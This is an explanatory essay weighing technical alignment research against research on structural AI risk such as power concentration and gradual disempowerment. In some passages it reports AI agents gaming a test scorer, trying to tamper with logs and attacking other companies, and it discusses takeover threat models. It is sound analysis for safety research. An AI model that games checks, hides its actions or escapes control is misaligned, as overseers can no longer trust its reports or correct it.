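# Should research on structural AI risk wait until technical alignment is solved?

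## What alignment, structural risk and priority mean in this dispute

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Research on structural risk studies the harm that can follow when AI changes competition, incentives and institutions, including harm that occurs when every system does what its owner asked. The two fields compete for some of the same money and people, and researchers disagree about how to divide these resources. Some hold that structural work can wait, because it will matter little if misaligned systems seize control, and because aligned AI could later do much of it better. Others hold that people could lose control of their future even to obedient AI, and that companies and governments are already setting the rules that will determine whether this happens.

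Part of this is a disagreement about facts and forecasts. A good part of it comes from the words, which different authors use differently.

### Intent alignment

The narrow meaning of alignment goes back to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". "Intent alignment" became the usual label for this, and Christiano used it himself in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

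The definition concerns motive, not competence. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still count as aligned. Similarly, a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted.

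Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise. Nobody has settled what it means for a neural network to "try". A system's aim may differ from the objective that its training optimised, just as humans do not maximise reproductive fitness even though natural selection optimised them for it. "What H wants" is even harder to define, since people often have no definite wish about the situation they face.

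A different gap matters more for questions of priority, namely who H is. A chatbot has a user and a developer, who may want different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, settles the conflict in the developer's favour. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm that the developer did not want.

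Neither version requires that H's wishes be good for anybody else. Alignment with humanity as a whole is a separate and much larger aim. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described the difference in terms of how many people and AI systems are involved. In "single/single delegation" one person hands tasks to one AI system, while in "multi/multi delegation" many people with different interests hand tasks to many systems. They also argued that single/single situations do not last, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about how to use it and will have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will reproduce what it can do. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch kept "alignment" for the narrow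 meaning and proposed names such as "civilizational alignment" for the aim of developing and using AI in ways that broadly fit human values.

A definition can imply a view about priority. Christiano preferred the narrow meaning of alignment partly because a broader one would include subproblems he considered "much less urgent". He was thinking mostly of an AI's errors about what is good, not of markets or states, so his remark doesn't establish how urgent structural risk is. But people who adopt his definition can easily adopt his ranking of problems too.

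### Structural risk

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article for the website Lawfare. They began by describing how people usually divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. Policy then focuses there too, with guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

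Their example of what gets overlooked is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody had to misuse them.

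A change in one agent's behaviour would have made a plain accident or a plain case of misuse much less likely, but would have left a structural risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving. Shah and colleagues later used the same test to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

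Social structures influence AI, and AI can also change the structures in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack, and AI that sifted surveillance data well enough to locate submarines and missiles could undermine that ability. States with purely defensive aims would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if the war itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw the same mechanism in less dramatic settings, such as markets where AI favours the biggest firms.

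Structure can also shape AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

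The Uber crash also shows why structural risk is hard to treat as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, describes structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" deserves, but one can ask how much a particular effort to change incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with another effort. The dispute about research should likewise compare kinds of work rather than kinds of risk, and preventing a single catastrophe may require several kinds of work.

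The post's author went further in a later comment, arguing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in some mixture, and that sorting cases by what they are "mostly" about adds confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites supporting evidence from an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit neatly into one category.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticised the older labels on different grounds. He argued that "accident" makes a foreseeable danger sound unpredictable, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, when the usual culprit accepts some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. Rohin Shah, first author of the later DeepMind paper, replied that "structural"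 has its own drawback, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. "Accident" does not have that implication, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

### Three test cases

The definitions classify the same events differently. The table applies them to an AI agent that breaks rules to pass a test, an obedient system that helps a leader seize power, and a thousand firms whose obedient systems together push people out of decisions.

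| Case | Intent alignment (Christiano) | The DeepMind scheme (Shah and colleagues) | Alignment with humanity (Critch's broader aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking agent | Failure, if it knew that its operator would object | Misalignment; a mistake if it did not know | Failure |
| Leader's obedient system | No failure | Misuse if the developer objects; otherwise unclassified | Failure |
| Thousand firms | No failure | Structural risk | Failure |

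Under the broad meaning of alignment, every case is an alignment failure. "Solve alignment first" then means little more than "make AI go well", and the dispute about priority disappears without anyone resolving it. The claim is substantive only if alignment means intent alignment.

The rule-breaking agent is no longer hypothetical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reported in a summary of the findings (2026) that the agents had found a universal cheat for their test within four hours. They then worked for days on ways to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The attempt to tamper with logs suggests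 that they knew their method was forbidden and so, unlike the buyer of apples, had not simply misunderstood what their operator wanted. About 1,200 agents used the board, and correcting one of them would not have stopped the rest, so the problem looks structural. If the agents were copies of one model, though, retraining that model would change them all.

The leader's obedient system passes Christiano's test for alignment, because it tries to do what its operator wants and succeeds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call the case misuse, but it is harder to classify under the DeepMind scheme, where misuse requires harm against the developer's intent. If the leader is the developer, or controls the company that is, the case is not misuse. It is not misalignment either, because the system disobeys no one. Nor is it structural risk, because one person could have prevented the harm by choosing differently.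 Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but this case is a large omission.

Lasting control by a few people over everyone else, usually called power concentration, thus falls between the definitions. For allocating research, it still counts as a structural risk, because better intent alignment does not remove it and may even help the leader. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment can make misuse easier, and that almost everyone has missed this because researchers tend to analyse misalignment and misuse without their social context.

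The thousand firms come from a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), which imagines software that could take over most of a manager's job. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow. Their goods are cheap, and courts see no evident harm to punish. Boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans, but not machines, need to survive.

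Critch argued that some processes continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different moments, and if one person wanders off, the others carry on. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than holding back a single member. Critch still thought the motives of individual systems matter. He considered it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give all the agents strong preferences against pushing humans aside and to reduce the competitive pressure.

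The AI systems in the story may not be obedient. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the software's early days to produce good business results. Under Christiano's definition, one can argue that these systems have stopped trying to do what their owners want, which makes the story an ordinary alignment failure repeated across an economy. Christiano was among those who objected in the comments under the post, where another reader wrote that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the story distracts from them. The test case in the table rules out the alignment-failure reading by assuming that each system keeps doing what its firm wants, and that each firm wants above all not to fall behind. Whether events could follow that course for long is the central question about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence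 as AI replaces people.

In the discussion of Krueger's post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave a clearer example, in which the generals of two countries each tell an AI system to win a war, even if that means killing enemies and bystanders. Both systems comply, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes counted this as neither accident nor misuse. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and that intentions are perhaps best understood as incomplete specifications. If so, even "what H wants" depends partly on what other people's AI systems are doing.

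There is stronger evidence for some of these cases than for others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that agents have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. The difference is real, but the way people record harm exaggerates it, because a deleted database has a date and an owner, while a slow shift of decisions away from people would produce few incidents to report.

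### How the question developed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 mainly for policymakers. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, and work on norms and institutions to begin before the risks became imminent.

In 2020 Critch and Krueger asked technical researchers a similar question, how important it is to prepare for a world of many people and many AI systems before it arrives. In the optimistic view they set out, people who already have reliable single/single systems could coordinate by ordinary political means. The Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supports this view. Two other examples support the pessimistic view: the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms interacted in ways that few had foreseen, and the First World War, when generals' tactics lagged behind their weapons. Critch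 and Krueger declined to predict which view would prove right, but made the value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before people need the answers in an unstable world. Critch's post later in 2020 added that computer scientists could help by showing in advance that a demand on AI companies is technically feasible, which makes it harder for companies to dismiss the demand as unreasonable. The 2021 story added the concrete disaster missing from these earlier arguments and drew the objections already described.

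Several papers returned to the subject in 2025, when the phrase "gradual disempowerment" also came into use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "Alignment is Not Enough" among the implications of multi-agent risks for AI safety. Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe now among the authors, named structural risks as one of four main areas but put them out of scope. They reasoned that each such risk often needs its own approach, and that an AI developer is badly placed to create the norms and institutions required. Neither reason is a claim that structural risks are smaller. Shah and colleagues added that some alignment techniques would help anyway, since regulators can demand more of a model if developers know how to train it toward an arbitrary target.

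### Size, order and the next researcher

People arguing about priority often confuse three questions: which problem is bigger, which has to be solved first, and where one more researcher would do the most good. The answers can differ, so a laboratory can leave a problem to others and still consider it the bigger one.

The size of a problem depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. People argue about size most readily, but it does little to settle priority on its own, because a huge problem may already have all the people who can usefully work on it, or nobody may know how to start.

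The question of which research should come first concerns whether alignment is what economists call a binding constraint, the one limit that must be relaxed before progress elsewhere improves the outcome. If one slow machine limits a factory's output, speeding up the other machines adds nothing. Calling alignment the binding constraint means that better institutions will not improve the future at all while alignment remains unsolved. This is a stronger claim than saying that alignment is the harder problem or that every good future requires solving it. Both of those could be true without alignment being a binding constraint on today's research. If there is a fair chance that other people will solve alignment, structural work done now is useful in the futures where they do.

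People also confuse the order in which the world needs solutions with the order in which work on them must begin. Even the Montreal Protocol, an example for optimists, came fourteen years after the scientific discovery that prompted it. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. An institution that becomes useful only after alignment succeeds may still need its first researchers well before then.

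The question about the next researcher concerns marginal value, which is the gain from one more unit of effort given what others already do. People who compare causes usually estimate it from a problem's importance, its tractability (how much of it a given increase in effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). Dan Hendrycks rated technical research areas this way in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. Critch's 2020 post did something similar, with scores that he called entirely subjective. He scored both interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. But he expected the neglect score for interpretability to fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, and the score for accountability to fall only from 7 to 5. On those scores, a newcomer in 2030 would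 probably add more by working on accountability, even though he rated the two fields equally helpful.

The answers can therefore favor different problems without contradicting each other. Someone may think alignment is the bigger problem, want most of the total effort to go there, and still advise the next researcher to work on institutions because so few people do. Someone else may fear structural failure more but send the same researcher to alignment because they think nobody knows how to make progress on structural risk. Arguing that structural research should wait altogether requires, beyond a ranking by size, either a binding constraint or good reason to think that later, more capable AI will do the work in time.

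## The argument that alignment has to come first

The fullest case for making structural research wait is that alignment is a binding constraint and that later AI will do the structural work. The argument is a dilemma about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

1. Superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned.
2. If it is misaligned, humans lose control for good, and their laws, norms and institutions make no difference (the takeover premise).
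3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems, structural ones included (the deferral premise).
4. Therefore only alignment needs work now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this view, which they call "all or nothing" and consider common among people who expect superintelligence. They cite older essays by Beth Barnes and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as examples.

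Several people assert the takeover premise without concluding that structural research should wait. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". But he recommends an international ban on building more powerful AI, and he counts gradual disempowerment among the ways humanity could go extinct. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, also expects the first superintelligences to be misaligned, but he rejects the deferral premise outright. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, argued that even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal".

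### What follows if misaligned AI makes institutions irrelevant

If the takeover premise is true, research on how to live with obedient AI is useful only in futures where alignment succeeds. If the probability of success is *p*, and a structural project would improve an aligned future by an amount *g*, the project's expected value is *p* × *g*. This is half of *g* when *p* is 0.5, a tenth of *g* when *p* is 0.1, and zero only when *p* is zero.

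Even the best-known pessimists do not claim that extinction is certain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares describes universal death as "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, he compared humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but sensible people stop the bus before they argue about the odds.

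A low *p* does not automatically favour alignment research either. The value of an alignment project is the amount by which it raises *p*, multiplied by the difference in value between an aligned and a misaligned future. That difference may be enormous. But if *p* is low because the problem is so hard that one more researcher would barely raise *p*, both kinds of work are less valuable.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, or that nobody builds it for a long time. Institutions cannot restrain a misaligned superintelligence that has already won, but they can affect whether and when a company trains one. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to develop new capabilities safely from the ability to measure the risk and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Alignment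 research contributes mainly to the first, while the other two depend heavily on governments and on competition between companies. So the takeover premise, even if true, is a reason to discount only the structural work whose benefits would come after alignment. It is not a reason to discount work on the race toward superintelligence, because that work can help prevent the takeover.

### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

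The best argument that alignment has to come first is in Soares's 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to carry over to many new domains, while whatever alignment its training produced will not carry over as well. He calls this the sharp left turn. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but once they became capable enough, they invented birth control. Much of their new ability came from culture rather than genes, so selection could not quickly correct them. Similarly, an AI's latest abilities may come from something other than its training process, and developers may then be unable to train the bad behaviour away.

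Soares applied this test to one research plan after another. One proposal was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it is plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen target, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to pin down than diamond. He endorsed interpretability research, but he doubted each of the three conditions he thought it needed to solve the hard part: that the tools would still work on a mind that had just changed radically, that people could steer a mind of that design, and that they would understand it deeply enough to do so.

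Soares also answered an imaginary Andrew Critch. He wrote both sides of most of the dialogues and warned that he had probably misrepresented some people. The imaginary Critch first proposed that the leading AI teams agree not to race or cut corners. Soares answered that the chance for this had passed around 2015. Even if the teams did agree, he argued, they would still have to use their cooperation to end the danger before somebody outside the alliance built a fatal system, and their leaders would have to be able to tell good plans from bad ones. He thought an alliance would relieve a lot of time pressure and supported attempts to form one, but he said it wouldn't solve the technical problem.

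The imaginary Critch then suggests global coordination, or regulation by a major state. Soares thinks this can't be done, and recommends that anyone who disagrees practise on something easier, such as pandemic preparedness, which the world had just been warned it needed. He adds that officials cannot distinguish real solutions from false ones, and that building an unaligned system gets cheaper every year. He concedes that good enough global coordination would count as winning, but sees no sign that the world is on course for it, and concludes that "we're still going to need technical solutions".

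This exchange discusses politics only as a way to prevent takeover. It does not address Critch's concern that, with many people and many AI systems, competition can push humans aside even if each system does what its owner wants. Someone could accept everything Soares wrote about the sharp left turn and still think this concern deserves research, though less than it otherwise would.

Soares was recommending only a small set of alignment research directions, because he thought they were neglected. He thought most newcomers to the field were working on questions that had little to do with the hard part, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem too hard to solve. A funder who believed his argument would have no reason to prefer a typical alignment project to a good structural one.

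### What a strict binding constraint would require

Alignment strictly has to come first only if the transition to superintelligence is sudden, as it would be in a sharp left turn, partial progress on alignment is worthless, and the years before superintelligence offer no useful chance to act. People dispute each of these conditions.

MacAskill expects a gentler transition. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, rather than ten or more. He gave a much larger jump a probability of 10 to 20 percent and said he could easily change his mind. He thought this forecast might explain much of why he and some of his colleagues differ in optimism. Most institutions would struggle to keep up with even three to five years of progress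 in a single year. If MacAskill is right, people are more likely to be able to correct mistakes along the way, but they still might not do so.

MacAskill recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each reduce the risk a little. Another commenter objected that these easier wins don't count as wins, because they probably would not bring the risk of takeover below 50 percent, let alone to a comfortable 0.1 percent. Krueger similarly argues in his essay that measures short of a ban may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

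This objection conflates whether the remaining risk is acceptable with whether reducing it is worthwhile. The acceptability of the risk matters when deciding whether to build superintelligence, but the value of another researcher depends on how much they reduce the risk, even if it remains too high. Cutting the chance of takeover from 80 to 60 percent would double the chance of avoiding it, from 20 to 40 percent, though the risk would still be above the commenter's threshold. Partial progress would be worthless only if safety were all or nothing. Soares's view is close to that, since he thinks alignment that fails at the sharp left turn fails completely. But it is hard to be sure he is right, and even a modest probability that partial measures help is enough to give them value.

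The last condition, that there is no useful period before superintelligence, looks weaker after the events of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name, recounts that Anthropic found by March that one of its models could hack at the level of a nation-state, and in April announced a project to head off the resulting security crisis. It also reports that agents inside OpenAI began to break loose in May and were attacking other companies by July. None of these systems took over, and people learned from them. A post excerpted among MIRI's updates mentions calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown. In 2022 Soares had said that he did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had.

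Soares answered this in the Exame interview by comparing company safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He argued that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once systems can succeed, there will be no second chance to learn from a mistake. He may be right that what engineers learn about weak systems will not carry over to strong ones, but political gains could still last. If a failed attack leads a government to develop the ability to inspect data centres, it can still use that ability when the models are stronger. So the period before superintelligence is useful at least for building institutions.

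### What MIRI did with its own argument

MIRI worked on alignment before almost anyone else and accepts the takeover premise more completely than most organisations. According to MIRI (2025), its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research to make superintelligence safe, but by 2020 its leaders had come to doubt that this research would succeed in time. By 2024, MIRI prioritised policy, communications and technical governance over technical alignment research. Its stated aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI now says that alignment is not on track, that extinction is the default outcome, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment.

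MIRI's budget reflects this. It projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It described its remaining in-house alignment research as "a small amount". MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), reports that its governance team had published six new papers.

That team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts terms that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people access to current, safe applications. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares a coordinated global halt with an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a world in which states keep each other's AI weak by threatening sabotage. It also examines what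 would have to be true for each arrangement to be viable. Soares proposed in the Exame interview that the United States and China treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He also wants researchers to turn from general-purpose systems to narrow ones, such as those for cancer research, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* (2026).

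This is close to a reversal of Soares's 2022 reply to the imaginary Critch. He still considers alignment unsolved and necessary, but he now expects more from politics than from another attempt at the technical problem, and he points out that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis. MIRI's estimate of how tractable alignment is fell far enough to outweigh its importance at the margin.

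MIRI's argument does not support all structural research, however. A halt deals with a race between companies and states, which is a structural cause of takeover, but not with how people would keep their influence in an economy run by obedient machines. MIRI's argument still gives a reason to postpone that second subject. But its example does undermine the inference from "alignment is the most important problem" to "the next researcher should work on alignment".

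### Would the builders of superintelligence rule, or die with everyone else?

The takeover premise is also a reply to people who fear power concentration. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody can yet decide what values the most powerful systems will have, because nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, a would-be dictator who builds superintelligence is more likely to be killed along with everyone else than to gain power.

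In one thought experiment, a magnate owns a superintelligence and orders it to make Mars habitable. A system that follows the order literally might strip the Earth for materials. Adding exceptions doesn't solve this, because the system still has to judge where each exception ends. A system that follows the magnate's intent has to predict which forests the magnate would sacrifice to finish a few months sooner, and how to treat people who try to stop the project by force. The magnate's wishes will also conflict with one another and depend on how the question is worded, and orders given while drunk will contradict what the magnate wants the next morning.

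A superintelligence could also partly determine what its owner wants, because it would be very persuasive. If it used that influence for convenience, it would end up controlling the owner. To avoid this, it would have to care about the person its owner would wish to be on reflection. Alignment theorists call the general version of this target coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Aligning an AI that deeply with one person may be nearly as hard as aligning it with everybody. On this argument, few outcomes lie between a failure that kills the owner and a success so complete that the owner could just as well have chosen to include everyone.

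People who reason this way can acknowledge that existing AI already helps governments with surveillance and censorship. They can also agree that if somebody did solve alignment, an AI with a selfish or cruel owner would be a catastrophe. But they argue that the world has to solve the technical problem before the question of whose values an AI serves becomes the pressing one.

The reasoning is strongest for a system that reshapes the world very quickly and rarely checks with its owner. A cautious ruler could accept a slower system that asks before doing anything irreversible, at least if no rival were close behind. More importantly, a lasting dictatorship may not need superintelligence. Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated internal security would probably require less capable AI than exterminating humanity would. Power could then be concentrated before anyone has to align a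 superintelligence, which would reverse the supposed order of the two dangers.

### Deadlines, irreversibility and clarity

Someone who gives up the strict constraint can still rank alignment first for more ordinary reasons, such as its nearer deadline. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned in a series of three lectures that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. A slow loss of human influence through markets and bureaucracies would presumably take longer.

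But a near deadline favours work that produces results quickly, whether or not it is alignment research. Christiano's own proposals include transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down until security and governance are ready. In 2022 Soares guessed that the theoretical research he most respected would need about a century at its recent pace to yield enough understanding of minds to align them. Short timelines therefore count against slow research on structural risk, but also against a good part of what people have traditionally called alignment.

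Irreversibility is a better reason to put alignment first. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments for expecting disaster, includes the premise that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Engineers usually learn from failures and legislators can usually repeal bad laws, so it makes sense to put more effort into preventing a mistake that nobody would survive. This is a good argument for putting alignment ahead of recoverable harms such as badly regulated markets. It is a weaker argument for putting alignment ahead of power concentration or lock-in, which people might also be unable to undo. Extinction would still be worse than many such outcomes, because survivors might eventually find a way to reverse them.

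The third reason is that alignment is a clearer problem. A researcher can train a model, catch it cheating, change the training and see whether the cheating stops, but nobody can rerun an economy to test a change in the same way. Soares's diamond example also shows clearly what success would involve, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a healthy balance between people and automated institutions. This clarity should make alignment more tractable, because researchers make faster progress when they can tell that they are wrong.

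Still, the most well-defined part of the problem may not be what decides the outcome. Soares complained that many researchers study some local feature of current systems, call it alignment, and so persuade themselves that the task is easy. If he is right, the experiments that make alignment look tractable measure progress on a different problem. A similar criticism applies to structural researchers, who can measure job losses or market shares much more easily than whether humans still control their future.

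### Does research on life after alignment assume too much?

A harsher criticism is that anyone who writes about life with aligned AI has assumed that the hardest problem is already solved. When a survey asked Krueger how societies could become resilient in the age of AI, he objected that the questions seemed to presuppose that humans would go on existing. Some people go further and hold that alignment is impossible. Shapira's *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* links to a podcast episode whose description calls the AI control problem "not solvable" and claims that AI can at best be made safer, never 100 percent safe.

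Krueger's complaint is fair when a writer forgets to discount for the chance that alignment fails, for instance by calling the distribution of AI's wealth the main question of the century without mentioning that humanity may not survive to receive it. But the complaint doesn't rule out research that is conditional on alignment being solved. A study of how to keep obedient AI accountable can be useful if there is a reasonable chance of obedient AI, just as a will can be useful even though the heirs might die first.

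The claim that alignment is impossible weakens the alignment-first position more than its rivals. If nobody can align superintelligence, alignment research can help only by proving this, and the sensible project is to prevent anyone from building such a system, which is mostly a task for institutions. The impossibility claim in the podcast description is also weaker than it first sounds. A guarantee of 100 percent safety may well be impossible, but people's chances of survival could still depend heavily on how safe they make the systems they build.

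### What the deferral premise offers

The other half of the dilemma does not depend on pessimism. The strongest version holds that a superintelligence with human values would build a good world directly, and that one that only answered questions truthfully could explain how to build one with human values. A more modest version holds that structural problems are problems of knowledge, bargaining and administration, and that a sufficiently capable, obedient AI would be better at all of these than today's researchers. A year of human work on designing a treaty would then be a poor use of time if an AI could do better in an afternoon.

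MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems they list. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months, and they think it could bring new tools for coordination and competent government. But they argue that other problems will arrive before superintelligence does, or will need groundwork that starts earlier.

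AI companies may already be planning on something like the deferral premise. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues against letting AI take charge. He claims that most of the companies' leaders know people do not want this but have no better plan, and that they speak vaguely of democratic solutions in the hope that humans and wiser AIs will work something out together. Mowshowitz is a critic, and some of the people he discusses reject his description. Jan Leike disavowed the supposed consensus in favour of handing over control, and Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitoring. Either hope justifies waiting only if people still have enough influence, once such AI exists, to act on its advice.

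## How humans could lose control to AI that does as it is told

By the time technical alignment is solved, people might have lost their influence over institutions, even if no AI system ever disobeys them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they need human work and thought. Once AI can supply both, institutions have less reason to look after people, and those that keep humans involved fall behind their competitors. A ruler or company head could also take control more quickly by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an order with machines that would obey it.

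Better intent alignment does not block either route, so the case for postponing structural research depends heavily on how plausible they are.

### Why institutions serve people

People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing where to work. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important part of human influence is a by-product of institutions needing people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

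In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas don't have to care about coffee drinkers to supply them with coffee, because they work mostly for their own benefit. Coffee drinkers have money to spend because they do useful work too.

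States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly, on whom the paper draws, argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. A state has a reason to build schools if it wants a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure in South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law.

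Culture depends on people more loosely. Ideas spread through human minds, and an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it. This limited how destructive an ideology could become and still survive, though it never prevented cruel ones.

The paper calls this rough fit between institutions and human wants "alignment", which is different from intent alignment. Its central claim is that perfectly intent-aligned AI could still destroy this fit.

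### One firm under pressure

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the pressure to automate with an invented company, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office, and a competitor buys them. Most customers just want a cheap hammer, so the owner must automate or go out of business.

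Loyal machines don't help, as a simple example shows. Suppose that if both owners keep their staff, the outcome is worth 3 to each, and if both automate, it is worth 2 to each. An owner who automates alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each owner does better by automating whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1. Even if each has an honest and devoted AI adviser, both end up with 2. The numbers are made up, but this is the standard prisoner's dilemma, and it can occur without any machine disobeying. The owners could escape it with an enforceable agreement, which optimists expect aligned AI to help arrange.

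Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect the pressure to be unusually strong. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. Firms and young workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Fewer people can then do the work, so returning to human labor becomes harder even before automation is complete.

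After handing its manual work to AI, Hammer Co. would probably hand over decisions too. AI would choose suppliers, set prices and plan investment, at first with the owner's approval. If a competitor's system closes deals in seconds, an owner who reads every contract loses business. The owner can keep the title and the right to intervene but use that right less and less.

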